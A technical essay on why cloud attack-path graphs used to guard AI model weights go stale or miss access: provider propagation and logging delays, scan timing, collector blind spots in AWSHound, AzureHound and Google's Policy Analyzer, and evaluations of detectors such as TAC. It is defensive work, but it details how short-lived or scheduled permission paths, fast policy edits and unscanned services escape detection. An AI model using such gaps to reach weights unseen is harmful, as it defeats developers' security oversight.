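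Suppose the nightly rebuild gives a reach set of 48 when the updated graph gives 7. An edge-by-edge comparison shows that the updated graph lacks the edge from the deployment role to the export job. The team traces this to an edit to the role's boundary that morning and finds that the index had no entry for boundaries. If the pipeline had only replaced the updated graph with the rebuilt one, that night's figure would have been right, but the same fault would have hidden the next such path. The pipeline should therefore save the differences before it replaces the graph, and the team should deal first with edges missing from the updated graph, since their absence can hide a path to the weights.

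Comparing the updated graph with a full rebuild can't reveal mistakes in the evaluator itself, such as AWSHound's possible error with trust policies, because both graphs rely on the same evaluator and would lack the same edges. Only a test against the live cloud would reveal such mistakes.

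## How quickly the graph goes stale

Even when every stage of the pipeline works correctly, the graph lags behind the current state of the cloud. The lag has several causes with different remedies, so a team should measure the delay from each cause separately.

Suppose the developer makes change A at noon by editing a policy so that the export role can read the weights. The provider needs some time to apply the edit across its servers, the effect delay $e$. It also needs time to report the edit, the reporting delay $r$. The collector may wait a while before it reads the new policy ($c$), and the pipeline then has to process the result ($p$). The graph shows the new path $r + c + p$ after noon, but the path works from $e$ after noon, so the staleness for this change is

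$$S = (r + c + p) - e$$

The effect delay helps the developer here because it shortens the time that a working path is missing from the graph. If the graph takes 4 minutes to update and the provider takes 2 minutes to apply the edit, the path is missing for only 2 minutes.

When someone removes a permission, the danger is a negative $S$. If the graph drops the path after 4 minutes but the provider takes an hour to withdraw the access, the path still works for 56 minutes after it disappears from the graph.

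### How long a change takes to work

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* says that changes take time to spread between servers and regions, that caching can add to this time, and that customers should check a change has spread before production work depends on it. AWS gives no figures for how long changes take to come into effect.

In Google Cloud, a policy edit typically takes 2 minutes to take effect but can take 7 minutes or longer, according to Google's *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours or longer. Changes involving nested groups generally take longer still, and removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them.

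That last point matters in an emergency. Suppose the running example is in Google Cloud, changes A and B are both in force, and the 40 engineers get the deployment role through a group. If the team empties the group, the graph will soon show a reach set of 8 (the original 6, the export role and the deployment role), but some of the 40 could still reach the weights for several minutes, or possibly hours. Withdrawing change A would be a better first step, because it is a policy edit, which normally takes effect in about 2 minutes, and it cuts off the engineers and both roles.

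In Azure, adding or removing a role assignment can take up to 10 minutes to take effect, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC*, but two cases can take several hours. The first involves built-in roles that give access to data and are assigned to a management group, a container for many subscriptions. The second involves changes to the groups or roles of managed identities, Azure's service identities for workloads, because the services behind them keep a cache for around 24 hours. If a developer removed a training cluster's managed identity from the group that may read the weights, it would be safest to assume that the cluster could still read them for about a day.

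Caches can also give a collector outdated data. After someone removes a role assignment, the PowerShell command that lists one identity's assignments may still show it for about 10 minutes. Microsoft suggests listing every assignment in the subscription instead and filtering the results.

A pipeline can allow for this by marking a removed edge as "closing" and keeping it in the reach set until the provider's usual delay has passed or a test request fails. It should also allow for open sessions, because an engineer who has already assumed a role can keep using it until the session ends, even after losing the right to assume it again.

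### How long providers take to report it

AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* says that CloudTrail, the service that logs requests, delivers its files to storage in about 5 minutes on average, but that this time is "not guaranteed".

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, tested this claim at Tracebit, a security company that watches CloudTrail logs for signs of intrusion. Cox measured the delay between each event's timestamp and the time CloudTrail wrote the log file containing it, using a week of events from Tracebit's own accounts. The average delay was around 2.5 minutes, and the 99th percentile was just over 5 minutes. Fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox examined the events that took several hours and found nothing unusual about them.

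The delay depended on how much activity there was. In the busiest region of Tracebit's busiest account, events from the service that issues temporary credentials took 2 minutes 44 seconds on average. In that account's quietest region, nearly all of them took five minutes. According to Cox, the first event starts a five-minute timer, later events join the same file, and CloudTrail delivers the file when the timer runs out. In a quiet region most events are the first in their file, so they wait the full five minutes. A developer who keeps weights in a separate, quiet account, which is otherwise sensible, should expect delays near five minutes.

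These are one company's figures from one week in 2023, and there doesn't seem to be a newer published measurement. A single customer on AWS's help forum, re:Post, reported waiting 10 to 15 minutes for failed sign-ins to appear, in *Why Does CloudTrail Take 10-15 Minutes to Log IAM User ConsoleLogin Failures?* Cox measured only delivery to storage. A collector that receives events through EventBridge uses a different route, which may be faster. Pathak's 2026 paper on cloud security tools, discussed below, gives the delay as "typically seconds" for event-driven designs but doesn't measure it.

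If permission changes behave like Tracebit's other events, about 1 in 3,000 takes more than 10 minutes to appear in the log files. In a cloud with 1,000 permission changes a day, that would happen roughly every three days.

AWS says its Config service, which records how resources are set up, sends notifications within minutes of a change, though AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as a best effort that can sometimes take longer. AWS also says that if a resource changes several times within a few minutes, Config records only the final state. Someone who granted the export role access to the weights and withdrew it three minutes later might leave no trace in Config, although CloudTrail would normally log both requests.

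Google's inventory can be out of date for much longer. Google Cloud says almost all updates are available in minutes unless otherwise noted in *Asset types*, its list of resource types, which includes some important exceptions. Data on permission policies can be about 36 hours late. Data from the original version of the IAM service, which covers objects such as service accounts, can be up to 7 days old. The inventory updates its data on Cloud Run functions, Google's counterpart to Lambda, only every 7 hours, and if an update fails, the data stays old until the next one succeeds.

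These are upper limits, and most changes may well appear much sooner. But a policy edit that takes effect after 2 minutes could be missing from the inventory for a day and a half. The exceptions aren't limited to one query method, so change feeds may be affected too. For the weights buckets and nearby roles, the collector should regularly read policies from the services that enforce them.

Microsoft says entries in Azure's activity log take between 30 seconds and 20 minutes to become available. It gives no typical delay for logs from Entra, its directory service, but warns that they can take up to three days to appear when a customer first routes them to an analysis workspace. A lack of entries during that period is therefore not evidence that nothing has changed.

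| Provider | Until a change takes effect | Until the provider reports it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | No figure given | About 5 minutes on average for CloudTrail log files; within minutes for Config |
| Google Cloud | Policies: typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer. Groups: several minutes, possibly hours | Mostly minutes, but up to about 36 hours for permission policies |
| Azure | Up to 10 minutes, or several hours in some cases | 30 seconds to 20 minutes for the activity log |

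### Waiting for the next scan

A collector that works on a schedule doesn't need change reports, but it has to wait for its next scan. Suppose it scans every $T$ hours, and a path opens at a random moment and closes $d$ hours later, where $d$ is less than $T$. The scan catches the path only if it opened during the last $d$ hours before the scan, which has a probability of $d/T$. The probability of missing it is therefore

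$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{d}{T}$$

A daily scan has a 96% chance of missing a path that is open for only one hour, since $1 - 1/24 = 0.96$. If the path stays open, the next scan always finds it, after an average wait of $T/2$ and a maximum of $T$, where $T$ is the time between scans.

| Time the path is open | Daily scan | Scan every 4 hours | Hourly scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% missed | 94% missed | 75% missed |
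| 1 hour | 96% missed | 75% missed | Found |
| 6 hours | 75% missed | Found | Found |
| Permanently (average wait) | 12 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

In the model, paths open at random times relative to the scans, but people and programs open many of them on a schedule. Suppose a release process opens a path every day from 10:00 to 11:00. A scan run at a random time each day would have a $(23/24)^{30}$, or 28%, chance of missing the path for 30 days in a row, while a scan that always runs at 02:00 would never find it.

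Varying the scan time fixes this. The seven-hour interval that SpecterOps suggests for session data produces 24 scans a week, one for each hour of the day, so it would catch the 10:00 path once a week. Random scan times would also work and would be harder for an insider to predict.

Another assumption is that scans are evenly spaced. Suppose a team scans daily at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00. That averages one scan every 6 hours, so the formula gives an average wait of 3 hours. But half of all randomly timed changes fall in the 12-hour overnight gap and wait 6 hours on average, while the rest wait 2, so the true average is 4 hours. Emergency fixes often happen at night, during that gap.

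The formula also treats each scan as instantaneous. A path that depends on two short-lived permissions may appear only if the collector reads two objects while both permissions are in force. If the collector reads the objects $g$ hours apart, the probability of missing the path rises to $1 - (d - g)/T$. Suppose changes A and B are both in force for the same hour, and the collector reads the export role half an hour before the deployment role. A daily scan then misses the path 98% of the time. If the reads are more than an hour apart, no snapshot can show the path.

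### Adding the delays together

With a daily scan, most of the lag is usually the wait for the collector to read the change. Suppose change A is permanent, the scan takes three hours and a full rebuild takes 15 minutes, as AWSHound's did. On average, the collector reads the new policy after 12 hours and finishes the scan an hour and a half later. The graph then shows the path after about 13 hours and 45 minutes, of which a faster rebuild could save at most 15 minutes.

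When change events trigger updates, the longest delay is usually in reporting the change. If the account behaved like Tracebit's, CloudTrail's log files would reach the collector an average of 2.5 minutes after the change. Rereading the role takes seconds, and re-evaluating one role's edges took milliseconds in the earlier estimate. But after a change to an organisation-wide limit, re-evaluating every edge could take 13 minutes, several times the reporting delay.

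Lost events keep the two methods linked. Suppose a fraction $q$ of events never arrives, the rest take $m$ minutes to reach the graph, and a full scan every $T$ minutes finds whatever the events missed. The average lag is roughly

$$(1 - q)\,m + q\,\frac{T}{2}$$

With $m = 3$, a daily scan and an assumed loss of 1 event in 1,000, the average lag is 3.7 minutes. But in a cloud with 1,000 changes a day, about one change a day waits an average of 12 hours for the scan. A team that reports only its average lag would hide these slow changes, which are the ones that matter, so it should also report the longest lags.

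### A year of changes in one Azure tenant

It is harder to find out how often permissions change in practice, because companies rarely publish such data. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) uses about 100 snapshots, taken over roughly a year, of one large organisation's Azure tenant (its directory and everything attached to it). The study covers only non-human identities, the ones that programs use.

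About 11,000 of these identities had at least one permission at the start. About 20,000 more appeared later, or about 55 a day, either newly created or back in use after a period without permissions. If they arrived evenly, a graph rebuilt once a day would be missing about 27 of them on average and 55 just before each rebuild. The true rate may be higher, since the data doesn't include identities that appeared and disappeared between two snapshots.

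This makes SpecterOps' advice that daily collection is usually enough for Azure seem too lax for a developer with weights to protect, but the study partly supports the reasoning behind it. Parisel grouped identities that had the same roles, then treated groups that merged over time as one family. At the final snapshot, 88.7% of these families still contained only one set of roles. Of the roughly 12,000 new identities that Parisel could observe for long enough, 99.2% came to share a set of roles with an identity from the starting population, nearly always when they first appeared.

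A new identity with a familiar set of roles can still be a threat, though. Parisel's grouping records the level at which an identity has a role, such as the subscription level, but not which subscription. Two identities in the same group could each read all the storage in a different subscription, and only one of those subscriptions might hold the weights, so the groups can't replace the edges of an attack graph.

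### Permissions that come and go

Parisel's paper is mainly about permissions that change repeatedly and return to an earlier state. In one example, a program's identity has the low-privilege Reader role when an auditor checks it, but at other times it has had the Contributor role, which can change resources, or the Owner role, which can also give others access. The auditor would rate the identity as low risk, but Parisel argues that its rating should reflect the Owner role.

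To find such cases, Parisel builds a graph in which each node is a set of roles and each edge is a change seen between two consecutive snapshots. A group of nodes forms a "privilege circuit" if each can lead to every other. The circuit is an "oscillator" if every edge in it has a matching edge in the opposite direction, and a "ratchet" if at least one doesn't. The example is a ratchet if the identity can go straight from Reader to Owner but can return to Reader only through Contributor.

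The paper describes ratchets as "irreversible escalation", which is stronger than the definition supports. Any identity in a circuit can return to its earlier permissions by some route, and the one-way step doesn't have to add privileges.

The idea is still useful for weights. Suppose change A is permanent, but the deployment role can replace the export job's code only during releases, which happen twice a week and last an hour each. The reach set has 48 members during those hours and 7 otherwise. Daily scans at random times would catch about four of the year's 104 releases. If the pipeline keeps only the latest graph, each sighting disappears the next day. If it keeps a record of past edges, one sighting is enough to show that the role regularly gets this permission.

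Like a long scan, a merged graph of all past edges can combine permissions that were never in force at the same time, so it may not match any state that existed. The team can still use it to find cases to investigate, then check the event log to see whether the permissions overlapped.

### How far to trust the backtest

Parisel tested whether a single short observation window can predict which ratchets persist. In the most active family, 132 of about 1,200 identities had persistent ratchets, meaning they showed a ratchet in at least 3 of 21 windows of different lengths. The strongest cases showed a ratchet in 18 of the 21.

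| Length of the short window | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of persistent ratchets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 snapshots | 93 | 6 | 71% |
| 18 snapshots | 94 | 0 | Between the other two |
| 21 snapshots | 95 | 0 | 81% |

The paper's claim of zero false positives therefore holds only for the two longer windows, and the better one still missed about a fifth of the ratchets. At the study's average pace, 21 snapshots take around 11 weeks to collect, which is slow for a warning about access to weights. A second family, with about 20 identities, produced 15 correct alarms and no errors, but these appear to be the same five identities counted once per window length.

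The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. All the windows end at the same snapshot, so each longer window contains every change in the shorter ones. A cycle in the last 15 snapshots also appears in the last 20 or 30, although the extra changes may turn a ratchet into an oscillator. Eighteen sightings in overlapping windows are therefore much weaker evidence than 18 separate ones, although the paper calls the windows independent. Parisel acknowledges that the predictions and the answers come from the same period, and that a test on later data would probably give worse results.

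Sparse sampling is another problem, since a hundred snapshots in a year average one every 3.65 days. By the formula above, the snapshots would miss a permission that lasts an hour 99% of the time, and one that lasts a full day 73% of the time. The spacing was probably uneven too, since elsewhere in the paper eight snapshots correspond to about two weeks.

Gaps like these can hide ratchets, but they can also create false ones. Suppose an identity always moves from Reader to Contributor to Owner and back through the same roles. If the snapshots miss the Contributor step on the way up but capture it on the way down, the data show a direct jump from Reader to Owner and a slower return. Parisel would then class an oscillator as a ratchet. Change events would resolve many such cases because they record the steps between snapshots.

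The paper covers a single tenant and leaves out temporary access that users request when they need it. Parisel says that the security relevance of the cycles is "assumed, not demonstrated". The study is good evidence that thousands of identities can appear in a year and that some permissions recur, but it doesn't show how often such changes open a path to anything valuable.

### When the rules are out of date

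Fresh policies aren't enough if the evaluator, like an old copy of AWSHound, doesn't know the actions that providers have added since its release.

Suppose the deployment role's policy allows every action in the service that runs the export job, except the one that replaces a job's code. With change A in force, the reach set is 7. The provider then introduces a second action that also replaces code. The policy allows it immediately because the exception names only the original action, so the true reach set becomes 48. Nobody in the company has edited a policy, so there is no change event, and a full scan collects the same documents as before. The graph stays at 7 until the tool has a rule for the new action.

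Before a tool can detect a new cloud action that gives control of a job, someone has to notice the action and work out what it allows, the tool's developers have to write and release a rule, and the customer has to install it. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) describes similar delays in tools that check clouds for known software flaws. Vendors' updates take hours to days to reach customers. Rules that also depend on how the customer has set up the software typically take several business days, because a person has to write them. These figures concern software flaws, so they are only a rough guide to how long a new cloud action might go unnoticed.

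Pathak proposes generating the rules automatically inside the customer's system. The system creates a rule whenever a public catalogue lists a flaw that affects something the customer has, and it runs the same check when a new program is installed. The tests used invented assets, and some also used a real catalogue. Once the data had arrived, finding a flaw took tens of microseconds instead of a full scan interval.

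The approach needs a catalogue that describes each flaw in a structured form, including what the flaw affects. The names in a provider's list of actions don't reliably show whether an action lets the caller take over a role. Pathak leaves uncatalogued attack methods for later work.

A team can still reduce the delay with a simpler daily check that compares the provider's current list of actions with the list in its tool. If a principal in an account that holds weights has permission to use an action missing from the tool's list, the pipeline flags the action for review. Until someone reviews it, the team can block the action with an organisation-wide limit, or treat it as a possible edge and accept some false alarms.

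Each graph should also record the version of the tool that produced it. When the tool adds the new rule, the reach set in the example jumps from 7 to 48 overnight, and an investigator who looked only for recent policy changes would find none. Running the new rule on stored snapshots would show when the path first opened.

### Whether the graph updates before an intruder acts

The lag matters most when someone is ready to use a path as soon as it opens. Suppose an intruder with an engineer's stolen account needs $a$ hours to notice and use a new path. If scans run every $T$ hours, the chance that one runs before the intruder uses the path is $a/T$, by the same reasoning as before.

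Pathak assumes attackers can exploit a newly published software flaw within hours. The assumption doesn't include timings for intruders in a cloud, but it gives a starting point. If an intruder needs three hours, a daily scan has a 12.5% chance of running before the intruder finishes, and a four-hourly scan has a 75% chance. If the intruder needs only 10 minutes, the chance falls to 0.7% for a daily scan and 17% for an hourly one. Even if the scan ran first, a 15-minute graph rebuild would finish after the intruder had acted. Change events that arrive in 2.5 to 5 minutes would usually come before the intruder finished, but would leave the team only a few minutes to respond.

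Refreshing the graph quickly matters less for a path that has been open for months. A daily scan would have found the path long before an intruder arrived, so the developer's exposure depends on how quickly the team closes known paths.

An intruder who controls a role that can edit policies can also create the path by granting themselves access, and can use it as soon as the change takes effect, which typically takes 2 minutes in Google Cloud. By the time CloudTrail or its equivalent reports the edit, the intruder may already be reading the weights. For principals that can edit the policies on a weight store or its key, the pipeline should therefore show the path before any edit happens, and the change event should trigger an alert without waiting for the graph to update.

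## What collection through provider APIs misses

An up-to-date graph can still be wrong because the collector never receives some of the facts that determine who can reach the weights. Later scans will miss the same facts.

If the collector misses a policy that grants a permission, the graph lacks an edge and may omit a real attack path. If it misses a policy that blocks one, such as a permissions boundary, the graph includes an edge that an attacker can't use and shows a false path. Omitted paths are more dangerous because nobody will investigate them, but a team that keeps investigating false ones may stop trusting the graph.

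### Accounts and objects the collector can't read

To scan a whole organisation, AWSHound assumes a role of the same name in every account. If an account lacks the role, AWSHound logs the failure and skips the account, as SpecterOps explains. One faulty account in 80 shouldn't stop the scan, but anyone who looks only at the finished graph may think that account is empty. The scan would still cover almost 99% of accounts, even if the skipped one held a copy of the weights. The pipeline should check the log and reject any run that failed in an account known to hold weights. AWSHound also reads most services region by region, so it misses resources in any region the team didn't select.

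In Azure, the same failure can occur without a logged error. AzureHound, the BloodHound collector for Microsoft's cloud, can collect data only on resources its role covers. SpecterOps recommends assigning that role at the top of the company's Azure hierarchy. If someone assigns it for a single subscription instead, AzureHound misses everything outside it. A team could catch this by comparing the subscriptions in the graph with those on the company's bill.

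AzureHound needs separate permissions to read Entra, Microsoft's directory. The team can grant a few broad permissions or many narrow ones. Narrow permissions expose less if someone steals the collector's credentials, but a later version of AzureHound may need one the team hasn't granted. SpecterOps' list of the resources AzureHound collects includes virtual machines, key vaults and container registries, but not storage accounts, where Azure customers keep files. A developer with weights in Azure should check that its storage appears in the graph.

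Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer lists who has access to a resource, but a query about one project omits access that the project inherits from policies on the folders and organisation above it. Queries about the weights should therefore cover the whole organisation. According to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*, the person running the query also needs a separate permission to see who belongs to each group. Without it, a group of 40 engineers would appear as one principal.

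Even with that permission, Policy Analyzer expands a group to no more than 1,000 members. If a group of 2,500 people could read the weights, at least 1,500 of them would be missing from the expanded list. The collector can avoid this limit by reading group membership from the company's directory. Policy Analyzer also limits how many resources it lists under each project or folder, to 1,000 in an ordinary query and 100,000 in a long-running one. This doesn't affect a query about one named bucket, but it could leave the weights bucket out of the results of a query about everything a principal can reach.

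### What AWSHound leaves out

SpecterOps publishes a list of what AWSHound doesn't collect, which makes it possible to work out how each omission would affect the running example.

Collection through AWSHound misses, among other things, the assignments in IAM Identity Center, the AWS service that signs staff in to many accounts. Identity Center creates roles in each account and keeps its own record of who may use them. AWSHound reads the roles but not that record. If changes A and B are both in force and all the researchers and engineers sign in through Identity Center, the graph contains the training, export and deployment roles but none of the 45 people who can use them. It therefore shows a reach set of 3 instead of 48.

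AWSHound also lacks collectors for some services that run code. SpecterOps plans to add several, including ECS, which runs containers, and CodeBuild, which builds software. If the export job ran in ECS, the graph would have no node for it and no edge for change B, so the reach set would stay at 7.

The commercial version doesn't cover every service either. In July 2026, SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) listed ten AWS services that the product covered at launch. The firm chose them because its consultants most often see attack paths there. That is reasonable for an ordinary company, but an AI developer may depend heavily on services that few of the firm's other clients use. The list doesn't include SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models, whose jobs also run with roles.

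AWSHound draws no edge from a principal to an encryption key in another account. Suppose changes A and B haven't happened, and testers have a copy of the weights in the evaluation account, encrypted with a key from the main account. AWSHound can show that the evaluation role may read the bucket but not that it may decrypt the files. A query that requires both permissions would leave out the role and the 20 testers.

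Failing to collect organisation-wide limits has the opposite effect. AWSHound can normally read these limits only from the account that manages the organisation. Without them it still builds a graph, but that graph may show access that the limits block.

| What the graph lacks | Situation | True reach set | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Center assignments | Changes A and B; all staff sign in through Identity Center | 48 | 3 |
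| A service that runs code | Changes A and B; the export job runs in ECS | 48 | 7 |
| Key policies that cross accounts | Neither change; the evaluation copy uses the main account's key | 27 | 6 |
| Organisation-wide limits | Changes A and B; a limit stops anyone from replacing the job's code | 7 | 48 |

AWSHound's S3 collector, which is off by default, reads at most 1,000 files per bucket, and users can't change that limit. The earlier 60-day training run saved 240 checkpoints. If each has 400 files, the bucket holds 96,000, and AWSHound would record about 1% of them. S3 normally lists files in alphabetical order, so if the developer numbers its checkpoints, the recorded files would probably come from the earliest and least valuable ones. The limit doesn't affect the reach set if the whole bucket is the target. But a team searching the graph for weight files, to find unregistered copies,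 could miss most of them.

AWSHound doesn't collect firewall rules or network routes, so its graph can't show which machines are open to the internet and may miss places where an outsider could start. The graph may also include attack paths that wouldn't work, because a firewall would stop someone from connecting to a machine they have permission to use.

### Gaps in the provider's inventory

Gaps in a provider's inventory carry over to any collector that reads it. Google's inventory updates its records of Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys, and Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, at the same seven-hour interval as Cloud Run functions. Google Cloud warns that the change history for these services may be incomplete, so an investigator can't rely on it to show how a training job was set up last week.

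Policy Analyzer can't analyse some of the policies in the inventory, including those attached to Identity-Aware Proxy connections. Identity-Aware Proxy controls who can connect to machines that have no public address, so if the weights were on such a machine's disk, the team would have to read those policies separately.

Change feeds also miss some updates. Google discards any update that is too big for its messaging service, which affects the graph in the same way as any other lost message.

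Policy Analyzer also evaluates only policies that allow access, not deny policies or limits on which resources a principal may use, so it can report access that is actually blocked. It also ignores access control lists, an older way of sharing individual files in Cloud Storage, so it can miss someone who has access through one. Google Cloud documents these limitations, but a team that used only the results could get both kinds of error from a single query. Turning on uniform bucket-level access for a bucket disables its access control lists, so they can no longer grant access that Policy Analyzer misses.

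### Access that bypasses identity permissions

Unlike an access control list, a shared key doesn't identify who has access. An Azure storage account has two keys, and by default anyone who has either can read all the account's files. The graph can show which principals have permission to retrieve the keys from Azure, but not who received a copy by email or found one in a script. Azure lets customers turn off shared keys for a storage account, which is safer than trying to trace the copies.

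A signed link has a similar effect on a smaller scale. It gives anyone who has it access to a file until it expires. The graph contains the principal that can create the link but not the people who receive it. A developer can limit this risk by making links expire quickly and refusing requests from outside its own network.

Passwords and access keys may also be in ordinary files. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) says the settings of Lambda functions often contain them. AWSHound is designed not to collect those settings, the functions' code, the scripts that run when a machine starts or the values in AWS's parameter store. This keeps secrets out of the graph, but the graph can then show only who has permission to read a stored value, not which identity the value gives access to.

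Suppose a researcher's access key is in a configuration file that 30 contractors can read. Before changes A and B, all 30 can use the key to act as the researcher and reach the weights, so the true reach set has 36 members, but the graph shows 6. The team could run a separate scanner that searches files for credentials and reports only where each one is and which identity it belongs to. The pipeline could then draw an edge from everyone who can read the file to that identity, without storing the credential. The team can remove those edges once it has replaced the key.

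### Permissions inside Kubernetes

Many companies run their jobs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes has its own permissions, which control who can start a job or change its code. The cloud provider's identity service doesn't hold these permissions, so a collector that reads only the provider's policies will miss them.

AWSHound shows which AWS roles a cluster's jobs can use, but it does not connect to Kubernetes. Suppose the export job runs in a cluster, and change B lets the engineers replace the job's code through Kubernetes instead of AWS. With change A also in force, all 40 engineers can reach the weights, but the graph still shows a reach set of 7.

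Jobs get roles in two ways, and for one of them AWSHound infers the connection from the role's trust policy without checking what is running, so it may draw a path through a job that doesn't exist. A second collector that reads Kubernetes directly could fix both problems if the pipeline matches the two datasets on the identities that jobs run as. Google's Policy Analyzer also leaves out Kubernetes permissions, so a developer on Google Cloud would need a Kubernetes collector too.

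### Showing missing data as unknown

An edge can be absent because the collector read the policies and found no access, or because it couldn't read them. If the graph doesn't distinguish these cases, a complete collection failure will look like an environment with no attack paths.

The pipeline can avoid this by reporting two sets. The confirmed set follows only edges for which the collector has read every relevant policy. The possible set adds every edge that the missing data might allow. If the rest of the data is right, the true reach set $R$ lies between them:

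$$R_{\text{confirmed}} \subseteq R \subseteq R_{\text{possible}}$$

In the earlier case where the collector loses access to the evaluation account, the pipeline should report 6 confirmed principals and at least 27 possible ones. It can't give a firm upper limit, because somebody may have added more testers since the collector lost access. If the collector has never read the account, the report should name the account without guessing a number.

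When AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can't read a resource, it produces an error finding instead of a list of who has access, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. It does the same when more than 3,000 principals inside the organisation have access to a resource, so a pipeline that counted the principals in its findings would count none for the most widely shared buckets. The error can also apply to one principal while the results for the others remain valid. When the customer fixes an analysis failure, AWS removes the error finding, so the pipeline should keep its own record of how long the gap lasted.

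Google also marks incomplete results. If a query in the web console takes more than a minute, the console shows partial results with a warning. When Policy Analyzer can't determine whether a condition applies, it labels the result "CONDITIONAL". Collectors need to save these labels with the results, or the graph won't show which results are uncertain.

It also helps when vendors publish what their tools can't evaluate. Plerion's *Entitlements analyzer coverage* says that the security company's AWS tool doesn't support resource policies or organisation-wide limits. Ignoring resource policies can hide paths, while ignoring organisation-wide limits can create false ones. These errors could offset each other, leaving a reach set with the right size but the wrong members.

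### Attack steps that tools don't recognise

A tool that has collected all the right policies may still not recognize that a certain permission lets one principal take control of another. Datadog Security Labs keeps a public catalogue of techniques for doing this in AWS. When the catalogue launched in December 2025, 27 of its 65 techniques (42%) could not be detected by any of the open-source tools Datadog had evaluated. That evaluation didn't include AWSHound, which came out eight months later.

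In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2026) tried to build a more complete set of rules. With two colleagues, they reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand, looking for any that could pass permissions from one identity or resource to another. They grouped the ones they found into 219 templates, each of which lists a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that connect them. For example, one template records that adding a user to a group gives the user the group's permissions.

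| How a principal gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting them | Attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| Having another service request them | Using a deployment service to change a function's role | 149 |
| Inheriting them | Joining a group | 6 |
| Running code | Replacing a function's code | 42 |
| Taking over credentials | Creating an access key for another user | 7 |

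More than two-thirds of the templates are in the second row, where a principal acts through another service. A reviewer could easily overlook these because the permission the principal gains may not appear in its own policy.

TAC, their detector, starts with the permissions each principal has and passes them along every active connection until nothing changes. It then checks whether the principal under suspicion can use any of its permissions to open a new connection, and repeats the process. In the running example, the deployment role would open a connection from the export job by using its permission to replace code, and would then gain the job's permission to read the weights.

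The researchers compared TAC with three existing tools. They had a language model write 2,500 AWS configurations, each containing an attack path that people then checked. They tested the tools on 500 of these, 31 small configurations from IAM Vulnerable (a public training project), and two large ones from real companies. The table shows the share of paths each tool missed.

| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
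|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated configurations | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 from IAM Vulnerable | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 from real companies | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The existing tools found between 19 and 22 of the 31 paths in IAM Vulnerable. These results look plausible because four tools found between 14 and 22 in an earlier test by the project's creator.

TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. If a tool finds all of $n$ randomly chosen paths, its true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

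$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 78% for the two real configurations, 9% for the 31 public ones and 0.6% for the 500 generated ones, but neither the public nor the generated set is a random sample of real paths. The three sets also aren't fully independent, which weakens the researchers' argument that success on all three rules out overfitting. The language model received all 31 public configurations as source material. It also worked from the same AWS documentation and earlier studies as the templates, so the generated tests may well omit any technique that those sources omit.

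The study didn't measure false paths. Every test configuration contained a real path, and the researchers credit all four tools with perfect precision "by construction", reasoning that each reported path consists of valid steps. But TAC's formal model has no separate term for a permissions boundary or a denial, so TAC could report paths that AWS would refuse unless another program removes blocked permissions first. Bishop Fox's 2021 article *IAM Vulnerable* says that the public project it describes includes some cases designed to produce false alarms, which could help test whether TAC reports such paths.

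The paper also says that PMapper misses all attacks that run code under another identity, but PMapper's documentation describes a check for one such attack, in which a user starts a machine with a more powerful role. The miss rates may still be right, but the paper's explanation of them is doubtful.

TAC usually took less than a second, but it took up to 40 seconds on the larger of the two real configurations, which had 251 identities and resources. AWSHound's largest reported graph had about 160,000 nodes. For very large companies, the researchers suggest splitting the analysis by account, but they haven't tested this. A split would have to preserve paths between accounts, such as one from an evaluation account to the main weights bucket.

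### Searching a configuration with parts missing

Hu and Khurshid also built a version of TAC for companies that don't want to give an outside auditor their full configuration. The company chooses which identities and resources to reveal, under anonymous names. TAC then sends queries about whether one of them has a particular permission, and the company can answer yes or no, or refuse to answer. TAC marks a permission as confirmed only after a yes and leaves everything else as unknown.

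Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the deployment role can reach the weights, and the developer reveals only that role, the export job and the export role. TAC might first query whether the deployment role can replace the job's code. If the answer is yes, a sensible next query is whether the export role can read the weights. A second yes confirms the path without the developer revealing anything about its other roles. If the first answer is no, the second query is less useful, and TAC would search for another route.

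The generated and real configurations allow thousands of questions, so the researchers trained a neural network to choose among them. They simulated the company's answers, including refusals. On the 500 generated configurations, TAC missed 57% of paths with 10 questions and 27% with 100. It used an average of 19 questions for each path it found. With 100 randomly chosen questions, it missed more than 90% of paths.

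TAC found all 31 paths in the public set with a limit of 20 questions, but those configurations are so small that only 27 questions were possible. Its result on the two real configurations is more impressive, because it found both paths within 60 questions and the three existing tools had missed them even with full access to the data.

A developer's own team could use the same idea when its collector has gaps. If one account is unreadable, the pipeline could calculate which missing permission would add the most principals to the reach set, and the team could ask the account's owner about that one first. Hu and Khurshid didn't test this use. Their 27% miss rate shows that finding no path in a partial configuration is weak evidence that none exists.

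### Measuring coverage

One can measure coverage directly by creating attack paths and checking whether the graph contains them. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) provides more than 100 test environments for AWS, each with a known weakness. In one, a user can reach a bucket by assuming three roles in turn. A tool that reports only the last role misses the user and the first two roles, which also have access.

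Datadog warns customers to use these environments only in isolated test accounts, because the weaknesses are real. The environments can therefore show whether a tool recognises each type of path, but not whether the collector can read the accounts where the developer keeps its weights. To test the collector's access, the team could create a harmless path in every production account, such as two test roles that lead to a bucket containing one empty file. The roles should have no other permissions. If a path is missing from the next graph, the team knows which account to check.

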